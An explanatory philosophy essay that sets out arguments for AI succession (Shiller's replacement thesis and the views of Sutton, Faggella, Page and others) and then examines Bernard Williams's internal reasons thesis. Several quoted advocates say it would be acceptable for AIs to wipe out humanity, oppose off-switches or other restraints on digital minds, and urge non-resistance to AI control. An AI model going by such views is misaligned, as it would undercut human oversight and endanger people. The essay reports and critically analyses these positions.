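# Williams's internal reasons thesis and impartial reasons to accept human replacement by AI

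## What is the impartial case for AI succession?

AI succession is the replacement of humanity by artificial minds as the main inhabitants of the future. It could happen gradually and by consent, as people have fewer children and leave more of the world to machines, or it could happen by force. Most people who write about it treat it as a disaster to prevent. A small number of philosophers and AI researchers instead make the replacement argument, which holds that humanity ought to make way for artificial minds because those minds could have better lives than humans do.

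If the advocates are right about how good those lives would be, does someone who wants humanity to go on have a reason to give up that wish, or to act against it? Many people hope there will be human beings in a thousand years, much as they hope their language or home town will outlive them, and it is far from obvious how the happiness of machines bears on that hope. The British philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) gave grounds for thinking it may have no bearing at all. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation, starting from what they already care about, could lead them to do it. Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon disagreed, holding that some considerations are reasons for everybody, whatever they want.

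### Kinds of reason

Philosophers use the word "reason" in two senses. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not it moves anyone. A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone acted. For example, a dinner guest who is allergic to peanuts might turn down a soup because she dislikes the smell, without knowing it contains peanuts. The peanuts are a normative reason for her to refuse, but her motivating reason is the smell.

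The replacement argument is about normative reasons. Surveys or anecdotes about how strongly people recoil from it do not refute it, because recoil is a fact about what moves people. Williams and his critics disagreed about whether normative and motivating reasons can differ as much as the soup example suggests, so that someone could have a reason that no amount of clear thinking would ever get her to act on.

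Reasons can also be impartial or partial. An impartial reason gives equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. A partial reason depends on the agent's relation to someone or something, such as their child, country or species. Suppose two girls fall off a climbing frame and each grazes a knee. Their pain gives every adult in the playground an equally strong impartial reason to help each girl. One girl's father also has a partial reason to go to her first, because she is his daughter.

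Partial reasons need not be selfish. The father gains nothing by comforting his daughter rather than the other girl, and a woman who hopes that people will be alive in the year 3000 will not live to benefit if they are.

### Shiller's argument

The philosopher Derek Shiller set out the replacement argument in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017). He opens by remarking that there is "something selfish" about the fear of being replaced, which conflates the two things just separated. The argument itself is more careful and goes as follows.

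1. People will have the power to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way they wish, including consciousness, emotion, the capacity for happiness, relationships, creativity and whatever freedom of will human beings have.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the traits that spoil human lives, such as ageing, unfulfillable desires, cruelty and arbitrary bias.
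3. We should not improve our own well-being at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice affects who those future beings are (the Future Nonmaleficence Principle).
4. Where a comparatively small sacrifice on our part would make future generations much better off, we should make it, again even if our choice affects who they are (the Future Beneficence Principle).
5. Resources are finite, and the land, energy, effort and raw materials that keep human beings alive would yield more well-being if people spent them on artificial minds.
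6. Humanity could make the change without great harm to anyone now living.
7. So once people can design artificial creatures with significantly better lives than human lives, at a more efficient use of resources, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and route the resources to them (the Artificial Replacement Thesis).

Shiller takes the two claims about artificial minds as assumptions. He only sketches an argument for the claim about consciousness, in a footnote. Neurons seem to work through functions that artificial parts could copy, so a machine with the right structure would act as we do, and we would then have considerable reason to think that it experiences things as we do. He supports the claim about vices by pointing to evolution, which selected traits because they helped our ancestors survive, not because they helped them live well. It would therefore be surprising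 if our bodies and temperaments were anywhere near the best available.

The identity clauses in the two principles respond to what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Suppose a government uses up its country's resources, and two centuries later life there is poor, though still worth living. The policy also changed who met whom and when they conceived. The people living then would never have existed under a thriftier government, so none of them can complain that the policy made them worse off. Most people still think the policy was wrong, and the Future Nonmaleficence Principle states this judgement but doesn't explain it. Shiller's example is global warming. We would be wrong to worsen it for our own gain on the grounds that its victims will owe us their existence.

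The main philosophical task is to get from a duty not to harm the future to a duty to benefit it. Shiller asks anyone who accepts only the first duty exactly how the two differ. They might appeal to the distinction between doing and allowing, since harming the future makes it worse, while failing to benefit it only lets it be worse. Shiller doubts that distinction in general. He suspects that it seems plausible because of a different distinction, between intending a bad result and foreseeing it, but neither duty is stated in terms of intentions.

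The other candidate is the difference between raising and lowering well-being, and here the non-identity problem helps his argument. If nearly every large choice changes who will exist, nobody can lower the well-being of particular people in the far future. We can only choose between futures with more or less well-being. Suppose, with invented figures, that policy A gives present people 10 and future people 50, while policy B gives present people 9 and future people 90. Someone who thinks of B as the normal course of things will describe choosing A as a harm, which the Future Nonmaleficence Principle rules out. Someone who thinks of A as normal will describe choosing B as a benefit, which the Future Beneficence Principle demands. The two descriptions cover the same pair of policies and differ only in the baseline.

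So the derivation is only as strong as the claim that there is no privileged baseline. Shiller grants in a footnote that a duty not to divert history onto a worse course could make sense if we could judge where history was heading independently of our own actions, but he doubts that anyone can do so when the future depends on the very choice at issue. I think most readers who care about humanity will reject the argument here. They will say that the default is obviously for humans to go on having human children, as they always have, and that engineering an end to this is a departure. Shiller has to hold that this default carries no moral weight, however natural it feels.

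His second argument is about mixed effects. Nearly every policy with large consequences for the far future will do some harm and some good. If we had special reasons against harming and no reasons to benefit that could balance them, we would have to reject policies that were good on the whole. That seems right, but it shows only that future benefits must count for enough to offset future harms. He also needs to show that they count for enough to require a sacrifice from people who could have left things alone.

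The argument also assumes that "future generations" can include machines, whereas the victims in the global warming case are our human descendants. Shiller supports this step with Julian Savulescu's Principle of Procreative Beneficence (2001), which holds that parents who can choose among possible children should choose the one they can expect to have the best life. Savulescu was writing about reproductive medicine, but Shiller treats artificial minds as another kind of progeny and regards it as morally irrelevant that they are made of silicon. He still prefers to rest the argument on his own principle, because the benefits would continue in every later generation, and a "perpetual utopia" is a stronger reason than one better-off generation.

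### What Shiller does not claim, and what he leaves out

Shiller says that the thesis does not justify forcing replacement on living people, or anyone's suicide. Humans could go extinct through generational replacement, or through a slow decline in which each generation is much smaller than the one before. The last humans need not be lonely, since they would have each other and their artificial progeny. People would keep the right to have natural children, because a right to reproductive autonomy may give them the final say over what kind of children they have.

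Shiller also deliberately leaves open how strong his conclusion is. In the abstract he refers to a "strong moral reason", while in the body of the paper he neither affirms nor denies an obligation and calls replacement "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". These are compatible, since a reason can be strong without amounting to a duty. He thinks it about as plausible that we should also eradicate all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial creatures, which would also end the suffering of wild animals.

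Shiller spends the rest of the paper on three objections. One is that imperfection gives human lives their depth. He agrees that obstacles make lives better, but argues that it would be an astonishing stroke of luck if humans had exactly the right amount of misery. He adds that designers could give artificial minds whatever obstacles, lifespans or romantic failures turned out to be good for them. He also notes that parents do not teach their children poor money management so that later solvency will mean more.

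Shiller replies to the suggestion that medicine could perfect human beings instead by arguing that evolution did not build our bodies for easy repair and that starting afresh will probably be easier. Even perfected humans would need food, space and farmland. The last objection is that human beings add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller answers that designers could make artificial minds more varied than humans are, that humanity has itself been ruinous for natural diversity, and that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings for the sake of variety. If a species has value in itself, a token number of people in small communities would preserve it. He calls this consistent with the spirit of his proposal, though it fits oddly with an argument for extinction.

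All three objectors accept Shiller's terms, and each tries to show that a world with human beings in it would contain more of something good for anyone, whether depth, perfected lives or variety. None of them simply says "they are my people and I want them to continue". Shiller deals with that thought separately, as an "understandable attachment" for which no "weighty justification can be found". He draws on the philosopher James Lenman, who argued in 2002 that it is not bad in itself for humanity to end sooner rather than later, and he groups attachment to our species with people's biases towards their own sex, subculture or race. Williams replied to much the same charge of prejudice in an essay that imagines benevolent aliens, and Peter Singer and Savulescu have answered him.

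Shiller acknowledges that a reader may take the argument as a reductio and reject one of its assumptions because the conclusion is unacceptable. He says such a reader could deny that we can create artificial minds or know that we have, find something irreplaceable in human beings, or hold that we owe the future little. A reader who wants humanity to continue because it is humanity might find none of these objections appealing. She questions whether the argument, even if sound, could give her a reason to accept replacement. This matters in practice because Shiller rules out force, so his proposal cannot be carried out unless people like her come to want it.

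### An invented calculation

The argument depends little on detail, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the Earth's resources can support 10 billion human beings, each at a welfare level of 50, for a total of 500 billion units. The same resources could instead support 40 billion artificial minds, each at a level of 90, for a total of 3,600 billion units. The artificial world is then 7.2 times better, because its population is 4 times as large and each life is 1.8 times as good.

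Shiller does not say whether adding happy lives makes the world better or whether only the level of welfare matters. His example doesn't depend on the answer, because the artificial population has both higher average welfare (90 versus 50) and higher total welfare (3,600 versus 500). Keeping a million humans for the sake of diversity would displace 4 million artificial minds, for a net loss of 310 million units of welfare, less than a hundredth of one percent of the total.

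The condition that replacement do comparatively little harm to living people protects them only weakly, at least if "comparatively" means compared with the gain. Suppose the transition destroyed the entire welfare of the last human generation, a loss of 500 billion units, and each later generation gained 3,100 billion units. Over ten generations, the loss would be less than 2 percent of the gain. In his own argument, Shiller reads the condition more strictly and says extinction would have to be possible "in relative comfort". But even this reading overlooks people whose central projects assume that humanity has a future, who could lose a great deal while living comfortably.

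Doubt about whether the artificial minds would be conscious also weakens the case less than one might expect. Someone who thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that they feel anything, and who gives their existence no value if they do not, should still expect 720 billion units from replacement, compared with 500 billion from humanity carrying on. Replacement has the higher expected value as long as that chance is above a break-even point of just under 14 percent. But choosing it on this basis means gambling humanity on an expected value, and many people who accept such calculations elsewhere would be reluctant to rely on one for a single, irreversible choice.

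Refusing to count impartially could change the ranking. Someone who gives each unit of human welfare more than 7.2 times the weight of an artificial unit would rank humanity higher. But better engineering could raise that ratio to 72 or 720, and a high enough ratio would reverse the ranking for anyone whose loyalty to humanity works as a fixed multiplier. Perhaps loyalty does not work that way, since a father asked how many better-behaved children he would take in exchange for his daughter is unlikely to name a number.

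### Who defends succession now

*AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), a commentary in *Philosophy & Technology*, traces the idea of AI succession to the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988 and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1994. It responds to a milder proposal by Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, who want artificial successors ready in case climate change or a pandemic wipes out humanity. The commentary questions what such successors would be worth if they had no subjective experience. It points out that few of us would pay for extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even if we could still do skilled things like playing the piano.

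Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is probably the most eminent living advocate of AI succession. In March 2025 he received the Turing Award, his field's highest honour. That autumn David Price interviewed him for a *Wall Street Journal* essay on people Price called "Cheerful Apocalyptics"; Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reprints long extracts. Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether any parent would want a button to turn a child off. When Price asked if he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, he replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". He added, "I think it would be OK" if humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

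In a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton put more weight on inevitability. He argued that no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. He concluded that succession, to AIs or to augmented humans, is inevitable. Sutton encourages people to think well of it from "the point of view of the universe", a phrase that the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick made famous. From that point of view, he ranks the arrival of designed minds with the formation of stars and the beginning of life.

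The four steps are a prediction, which is not a reason to welcome the predicted outcome. Sutton is open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad". Patel objected that the Bolshevik Revolution was also change, and that one would have wanted to know what kind of change it was before supporting it. Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good, but said that people should avoid feeling entitled to it because they were here first. He also wants change to be voluntary, which is in tension with his answer to Price.

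In the same conversation he said that it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as our offspring and be proud of them, or as something alien and be horrified. This is no longer the point of view of the universe, since pride in one's offspring is partial. The thought is that our partiality could extend to machines. The economist Robin Hanson develops this idea in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a descendant is any later thing that one causes to share one's features, whether through DNA or in some other way. AIs inherit nearly everything in our culture that they can, so he concludes that they are literally our descendants, and he adds that evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants. A commenter made what seems to me the right reply: people rarely care about descendants as such, but about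 humanity and particular people they have relationships with. The tendency of evolved creatures to indulge their descendants also doesn't settle whether they have reason to.

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur and AI market researcher, gave the movement its slogan, the "worthy successor". *Wired* reported on his San Francisco symposium of that name in June 2025, in an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. There, Faggella defined the aim of advanced AI as an intelligence so capable and wise that "you would gladly prefer" that it, rather than humans, decide where life goes next. Read literally, this definition makes worthiness depend on what "you" would prefer, so no AI yet qualifies as a worthy successor for someone who would never prefer this.

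Faggella staged another symposium in New York in September 2025, and Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) described it the following May. He told the audience that they could tie their moral hopes to human chromosomes forever "or we could ask the cosmic questions". He compared consciousness to a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to the torch that carries it at present. He asked whether we should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and experience kinds of bliss and value we can't imagine. This is Shiller's argument without the calculations. A researcher from a large AI company told the reporter over drinks that he did not mind if no humans survived, since AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

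Some in the audience wanted to enhance human beings or merge them with machines, and the former congressman Brad Carson had come to argue that AI should remain a tool. Outside the symposium, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded the pro-acceleration movement e/acc, has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". It is unclear how many people think this way. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told Price that the number is small but that they are "positioned in stations of great influence", and Vox found staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the New York audience. Both accounts are impressions from conferences, and attending a symposium does not mean agreeing with its host.

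The debate over AI succession is easily confused with a debate over whether humans should hand control to AIs. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, distinguishes successionists, who would let AIs kill humans or trample their interests, from "handoverists", who think that human interests might be best served with well-aligned AIs in positions of control. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues for giving such AIs most high-stakes decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls turning governance over to AI "a terrible idea" in a statement quoted in full by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Being Against Handoverism*. A person wholly partial to humanity could support a handover on Alexander's grounds, since he defends it as good for humans. Shiller's gradual and voluntary extinction fits neither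 of Alexander's descriptions, because it doesn't trample human interests but leaves no humans to benefit.

### Accepting succession, bringing it about, and not resisting it

Advocates of succession ask for three different things, often together. The first is to accept succession, which means regarding a future without human beings as good, or at least being at peace with it. The second is to bring it about by building the successors, funding them, or having artificial children in place of human ones. The third is not to resist it, which means forgoing measures such as installing off-switches, passing restrictive laws or training AIs to serve human ends.

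A shopkeeper may accept that the new supermarket will serve the town better than she does. It does not follow that she has a reason to close early and send it her customers, or even to withdraw her objection to its planning application. She may have such reasons, but someone has to say what they are, and "the town would be better off" may not be enough, given what the shop means to her.

Shiller asks people to bring succession about, slowly and by consent. So does Faggella, whose podcast blurb for *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”* introduces a discussion of how we should "define and create" one. Verdon wants successors built as fast as possible. Google's co-founder Larry Page asked for non-resistance, contending, according to extracts on Slashdot, that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds. Sutton mostly asks people to accept succession, though his remarks about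 off-buttons and entitlement also ask for some non-resistance. If succession is inevitable, he can ask for little beyond acceptance, but he allows that some versions would be much worse than others, so people would still have plenty to resist.

An argument that supports one of these requests may not support another. Shiller's premises support creating beings with better lives when this takes little sacrifice from people who consent to it. He says he is not proposing force, and he leaves everyone free to have human children. His premises give no one a reason to let AIs take the world from people who want to keep it. Defending Sutton's answer to Price, that it would be OK if AIs wiped us out for the sake of a better universe, would require the further premise that the better future outweighs the wishes of the people in its way.

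## What is an internal reason?

Suppose a better future would outweigh the wishes of the people who oppose it. Someone with those wishes could still ask what reason she has to accept it. The answer depends on what it is for a person to have a reason, and Bernard Williams gave the most debated account of that.

Williams set out the thesis in *Internal and external reasons*, published in 1979 and reprinted in 1981. (Most writers date it to 1980, a mistake that probably goes back to Williams's own note in the reprint, according to Finlay (2009) in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*.) He begins with an ambiguity in sentences like "you have a reason to see a doctor." On what he calls the internal interpretation, the sentence is true only if seeing a doctor would serve some motive of yours. On the external interpretation, its truth doesn't depend on your motives. At this stage he is distinguishing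 two interpretations of a sentence, and he leaves open whether there are two kinds of reason.

Harrison and Craig (1998), in *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)*, warn that most philosophers use "internal" to mean internal to morality, whereas Williams means internal to the person. He therefore calls a reason internal if it rests on a desire the person already has, while most other philosophers would call that reason external.

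### The simplest model and four corrections

On the simplest version of the internal interpretation, a person has a reason to do something if, and only if, doing it would satisfy one of their desires. People sometimes attribute this model to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Williams thinks Hume's own views were more complex, so he calls the model "sub-Humean". He also thinks it too simple, and he improves it by stages. He uses the letter S for a person's "subjective motivational set", which is everything that can move them to act. Along the way he arrives at four propositions about internal reason statements:

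1. An internal reason statement about someone is false if their S lacks an appropriate element.
2. An element of S gives someone no reason for an act if the element itself depends on a false belief, or if they are wrong to think that the act would satisfy it.
3. People can be wrong about their internal reasons. They can believe in one that they don't have, and they can have one without knowing it.
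4. People can discover their internal reasons by deliberating.

The rule about false belief comes from the following case. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. It seems very odd to say that he has a reason to mix the stuff with tonic and drink it, and natural to say that he only thinks he has one. Yet if he drinks it, we can explain what he did by giving his reason, and the explanation has the same form as it would if his belief were true.

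Williams holds that a man who mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink it, though he would be acting rationally relative to his false belief. If the man's desire did give him a reason, internal reasons would only explain what people do, and Williams wants them to bear on the agent's rationality as well. On his rule, a desire gives no reason if it depends on a false belief, or if the agent is wrong about what would satisfy it. The rule has two parts because we can describe the man's desire in two ways. If he wants to drink what is in this bottle, the desire itself depends on a false belief. If he wants gin, the desire is fine, but he is wrong about what would satisfy it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, the man even has an internal reason not to drink, since he would want to leave the petrol alone if he realised what it was.

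The dinner guest who doesn't know about the peanuts wants to stay well, so she has an internal reason she is unaware of. Williams adds that the unknown fact has to bear fairly closely and immediately on what the person is doing, though he doesn't try to say exactly how closely. Otherwise, we say only that she would have a reason if she knew.

People can also be unaware of part of their own S. An unconscious wish gives someone a reason for an act only if the act could answer a practical question that arises partly from the wish. For example, a man who resents his father might keep mislaying the watch his father gave him. The resentment may explain why he loses the watch, but it gives him no reason to lose it, because losing it only symbolizes what he feels and doesn't get him anything he wants.

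In all these cases "a reason" means one consideration among others. A person can still have a reason to go to a party when they have a stronger reason to stay at home.

### What deliberation can do, and what it starts from

On the sub-Humean model, deliberation is only a matter of finding means to ends. Williams thinks that this is only one kind of deliberation, and that merely discovering that one thing leads to another is not yet practical reasoning. Someone reasons practically when they consider, for example, which way of getting what they want would be cheapest or most pleasant, and the other things they care about govern that choice.

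Deliberation can do much more. Suppose a nurse wants to work abroad and to look after her ageing father. She may see that she can do both if she does them in the right order. If the foreign post is open only this year, she has to consider which matters more to her. Williams stresses that she can do this without supposing that the two provide different amounts of a single commodity. The welfare units of the replacement argument are a commodity of this kind. She may also have to work out what would count as looking after her father, since he might hate to have her move in. Williams calls this finding a constitutive solution, and his own example is deciding what would make for an entertaining evening.

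She may also lose her desire for the job by imagining it in detail, with its night shifts and its shared flat. Williams thinks that people often favour some development only because they haven't imagined concretely what it would be like, and that they may stop wanting it once they do, either by themselves or because others persuade them. Imagination can also create new desires. He remarks that these possibilities matter in politics as well as in private life.

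Deliberation can add to S and take away from it, so a person may end up with a reason to do something she had never seen any reason to do. But her deliberation always starts from what she currently cares about.

S contains more than desires. Williams uses "desire" as a formal label for everything in it, including dispositions of evaluation, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties and the projects people have committed themselves to. Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, suggests that Williams wrote so much about desire because he was replying to a paper by the philosopher Martin Hollis on how desire relates to reason. Williams removed the references to Hollis when he reprinted his own paper.

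Commentators disagree about how far this widening goes, and Finlay distinguishes two readings. On one, everything in S resembles a desire: it is an attitude in favour of something and seeks satisfaction. Many philosophers read Williams this way, and so call his theory "desire-based" despite his disclaimers. On the other, S includes anything in a person's psychology that affects what could move them, even a bare disposition to respond to a certain kind of thought. The difference matters when someone has no wish for a thing but a good argument for it could move them. On the wider reading, that capacity is already part of their S.

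Williams accepts that the limits of deliberation are vague. He sees a continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion, with no fixed boundary, and he counts it a merit of his theory that it preserves this vagueness. *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason* traces the vagueness partly to the fact that deliberation is guided by imagination rather than rules. For some people, it will therefore be neither clearly true nor clearly false that they have a reason to do something. This makes the thesis harder to apply than the four propositions suggest. We can easily say that the man has no reason to drink petrol, but it is much harder to say what a person might come to want after a year of conversation with someone wise.

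### The medicine and the army

Williams then considers whether S should include a person's needs. We naturally say that people have reason to pursue what they need, but someone may have no interest in doing so. His example is a person who needs medicine but consistently and persuasively denies any interest in preserving his health. Williams concludes that this person has no reason, in the internal sense, to take the medicine if he really has no such interest, if this isn't the result of a false belief, and if no deliberation could lead him from his existing motives to a motive for taking it.

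Many readers will resist this. Williams replies that these assumptions are strong and that we seldom think we know them to be true of anyone. When we insist that the patient has a reason, we usually suspect that at some level he must want to be well, in which case we are still making an internal claim, though one that is optimistic about what he wants.

Williams gives the example of Owen Wingrave, from a Henry James story. All Owen's male ancestors were soldiers, and his family tell him that family pride requires him to join the army. Owen has no motivation to join. He hates everything about military life, and all his desires lead elsewhere. His family might well say that there is a reason for him to join, and they would not take this back on learning that no deliberation from his subjective motivational set could lead him to enlist. So they mean it in the external sense.

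The two cases suggest a test for which kind of claim a speaker is making. Suppose we convinced her that no amount of clear and imaginative thinking would lead from the other person's S to the act she recommends. Her claim was internal if she then withdraws it and external if she repeats it. Williams goes on to argue that external claims are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else.

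### The later wording

Williams restated the thesis several times. In *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame* (1995), a paper dating from 1989, he remarks that something in his earlier wording "easily leads to misunderstanding". There he says that a person has a reason to do something only if they could reach the conclusion to do it "by a sound deliberative route" from the motivations they already have (their S). In a 2001 postscript he shortened this to say that someone has a reason to act only if there is a sound deliberative route from their S to their acting. According to *Practical reason* (2006), a chapter in a book on Williams, he preferred the 2001 version.

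On the sub-Humean model, someone has an internal reason to do something only if it would satisfy one of their desires. In Williams's later wording, they have one if they can reach the act by reasoning from what they care about. A man who visits a friend's grave every year may not be satisfying any desire or advancing any aim, but his loyalty to the friend can still give him a reason to go.

The other change is from "if and only if" to "only if". Williams describes the sound deliberative route as "at least a necessary condition" of having a reason. A person without such a route has no reason, but having a route does not by itself establish that she has a reason. Similarly, a passenger needs a ticket to board a plane, but she must also turn up on time. Williams needs only the necessary condition to deny that someone has a reason, and people unmoved by the replacement argument will want to know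 whether such a route really is necessary.

Finlay takes sound deliberation to be imaginative and valid thought that starts from beliefs free of error. Williams therefore corrects people's facts and logic, but he does not add prudence or morality to their motives. He has to justify this difference, because otherwise a critic could define sound deliberation to include concern for others, which would give everyone moral reasons by definition. In a passage from the 1989 paper, quoted in Sobel's *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action* (2001), Williams explains that any rational deliberator already has an interest in being correctly informed and in reasoning correctly. Anyone who thinks that all rational deliberators are also committed to morality has to argue for it.

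Sobel agrees with Williams that sound deliberation involves knowing the facts, but he finds Williams's argument for this poor. The argument is that everyone rational wants to be correctly informed, and Williams doesn't defend that claim, though he demands an argument from the moralist. Even if every rational agent did want to be correctly informed, this would show only that they have a reason to inform themselves, not that being informed is part of deliberating soundly. Similarly, if every rational agent preferred great works of art to bad copies, it would not follow that sound deliberation has to take place in front of great works of art.

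Williams could appeal to the petrol case, where hardly anyone thinks that the man has a reason to drink. But his critics can also appeal to what we find natural to say about cases. Most people find it just as natural to say that a cruel man has a reason to stop, whatever he cares about.

*Are "Internal Reasons" Normative?* (2015), a blog post, argues that Williams faces a dilemma. If an internal reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act and also meets a condition about motives, then we must already understand what it is to count in favour of an act without that condition, and so external reasons make sense after all. If an internal reason is only a connection between an act and someone's motives, then it is a psychological fact and doesn't count in favour of anything.

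A reader replied in the comments by quoting the 1989 paper, in which Williams insists that internal reason statements have normative force. To say that someone has a reason is to say more than that he is now disposed to act, and we need the idea of a reason to discuss what people should become disposed to do. The reader added that Williams states a necessary condition, not a definition, so he never had to reduce reasons to facts about motives. The blogger, unpersuaded, answered that if there is more to having a reason than the condition about motives, we should be able to isolate that extra element and think about it without the condition. Derek Parfit's criticism of Williams starts from much the same thought.

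### Egoism, wanting and Hume

Internal reasons need not be egoistic, although the thesis is commonly misread as egoism, the view that only a person's own interests give them reasons. In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), Williams says that a person's projects need not be egoistic and that "one hopes" some of them are not. At the end of the paper, he says that we can define notions of rationality that are not purely egoistic. He also denies that it is irrational, in any sense in which he can understand the question, to have motives that come from a sense of fairness. For example, a voter whose single vote will change nothing can still have a reason to vote, because she thinks that somebody should and sees no ground for excusing herself in particular.

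Queloz adds that the contents of S need not be self-centred either. A Romantic composer may be unselfish and still insist on writing the great opera himself, but the woman who hopes that there will be people in the year 3000 doesn't mind who brings this about. If someone cares equally about every being that can suffer or be happy, wherever it lives and whatever it is made of, that concern belongs to her S and gives her entirely impartial internal reasons.

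Williams gives self-interest less authority than egoists do. Harrison and Craig contrast him with Henry Sidgwick, who thought that reason requires people to care equally about all times in their lives. For Williams, a man has a reason to weigh his distant future as heavily as next week only if his psychology is prudent in that way. An egoist would say that the patient who needs the medicine obviously has a reason to take it.

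Williams's view also does not imply that people have reason to do whatever they want. The man with the bottle wants to drink what is in it but has no reason to. The nurse wants the foreign post, but if her wish would not survive imagining the job clearly, it is at best doubtful that she has a reason to take it. People also have reasons to do things they don't want to do at all, such as having a tooth out. However, Williams does not disqualify desires for being regrettable, imprudent or deviant, which he says raise different issues. So a spiteful wish that survives full information and clear imagination can give someone a reason. A critic who finds this intolerable has understood Williams on this point and disagrees with him.

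Williams's view is partly Humean. Hume argued that reason alone cannot produce a motive, and Williams agrees that deliberation must start from the agent's existing motivations. In the 1989 paper he refers to his proposal's "Humean origins". But he drops the idea that all reasoning about action concerns means to ends, includes much more than desires in the agent's motivational set, S, and thinks that reasoning can give people new motives.

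Williams's view is compatible with Immanuel Kant's, which most people regard as the opposite of Hume's. Kant thought that anyone who deliberated correctly would recognise the demands of morality, whatever they cared about to begin with. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Williams calls this a "limiting case of internalism", since on Kant's view a route leads to morality from every possible S. Williams didn't believe that there are such routes, but a Kantian who found one could accept his thesis and still hold that everybody has moral reasons.

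### Making sense of someone else

T. M. Scanlon and many others take Williams to be telling people what to count as a reason. On this reading, a person deciding what to do could use the thesis as a test, asking whether she could reach the act by deliberating from something in her subjective motivational set (S). Queloz thinks this would make her deliberate in a peculiar way.

When a woman who believes that every human being deserves equal consideration acts on this belief, she doesn't think "I have a desire for equality, so I have a reason to treat these people equally". Her own desires seem irrelevant to her, and she would misunderstand her own belief if she thought her reason depended on them. Williams criticises acting out of a conception of oneself as someone with fine moral motives, which he calls "moral self-indulgence". A generous person thinks about what someone needs, not about her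 own generosity. It would be strange if Williams meant his internal reasons thesis to recommend the same attention to one's own motives.

Queloz's solution is to separate what makes it true that someone has a reason from how the reason looks to her. He compares S to the eyes, which we need in order to see but which do not appear in our own field of vision. Likewise, the woman would have no reason to treat people equally if she lacked certain dispositions, but she need not think about those dispositions. She expresses them by thinking that everyone deserves equal consideration. Williams made much the same point in 2001 when he said that someone who thinks "that is a reason for me" need not think that it is one in virtue of his S, because having the disposition just is being inclined to think such thoughts and act on them.

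According to Queloz, anyone trying to understand another person needs to think about S. An anthropologist who lives long enough among people with unfamiliar customs can learn to see what counts as a reason for them, and can even reason as they do, without coming to share their reasons. Williams called this the ethnographic stance. He compared the stance his thesis implies towards an agent to that of an imaginative and well-informed adviser who takes the words "if I were you" seriously. Queloz reads the thesis as a claim made from the ethnographic stance to explain why different considerations make sense as reasons to different people. Williams remarked that the thesis would be pointless if everybody had the same S. We can also take the ethnographic stance towards ourselves, and notice that our own reasons reflect what we happen to care about.

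This reading raises two worries. The philosopher Brad Hooker suggested in 1987 that the thesis serves no purpose if people need not consult their motives when they deliberate. Queloz replies that it still explains what gives reasons their force for people, which can reassure someone who suspects that moral demands are merely imposed from outside. The second worry is that this explanation may do harm, because a woman who comes to see her belief in equality as the product of dispositions she might not have had could begin to lose confidence in it.

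Queloz finds an answer in Williams's last books, where Williams takes practices such as truthfulness one at a time and asks whether people who look at a practice from outside, in light of everything else they care about, would still find that they need it. If they would, understanding where the practice comes from can strengthen their attachment to it. Some practices will fail this test, and Queloz accepts that people may then have to give them up.

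Queloz describes his interpretation as a rational reconstruction that draws on everything Williams wrote later, so it is better evidence of what the thesis became than of what Williams had in mind in the 1970s. The 1979 paper does say that people can discover their internal reasons by deliberating, which may sound like the test that Scanlon describes. But Queloz points out that they discover the conclusion, "I have a reason to do this", and that Williams never says they must reach it by inspecting their motives. Williams's later texts support Queloz on this point. This also matters to anyone who wants humanity to continue. She can simply think that there ought to be people, without arguing from her own wish that humanity continue. On Williams's view, that thought can express what she cares about without being about herself.

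## Why does Williams reject external reasons?

Someone could accept this account of internal reasons and still think people have other reasons too. An advocate of replacement might concede that a woman devoted to humanity has no internal reason to make way for artificial minds, but insist that the quality of those minds' lives gives her a strong reason to do so. Williams argues that nobody has external reasons of this kind. His argument takes up only a few pages of *Internal and external reasons*, and philosophers still disagree about what it is and whether it works.

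### The argument

Williams supposes that someone has an external reason and asks what else would have to be true of her.

1. If a consideration is a reason for someone to act, she could act for that reason, and it would then appear in a correct explanation of her action.
2. Only something that motivates a person can explain what she does intentionally. An external reason can hold for someone who has no motive to act on it, so it cannot explain an action by itself.
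3. Something psychological has to connect the reason with the action. The obvious candidate is her belief that the consideration is a reason for her.
4. Believing this gives her some motive to act, though perhaps not a strong enough one. She had no such motive before, so in coming to believe it she acquires a new one.
5. The defender of external reasons needs her to acquire the motive in the right way, by coming to believe the reason statement because she is thinking correctly. So the statement must at least imply that if she deliberated rationally, she would come to have the motive, whatever motives she started with.
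6. Rational deliberation starts from motives that a person already has. She has none that leads to the new motive, because if she had one, the reason would have been internal all along.
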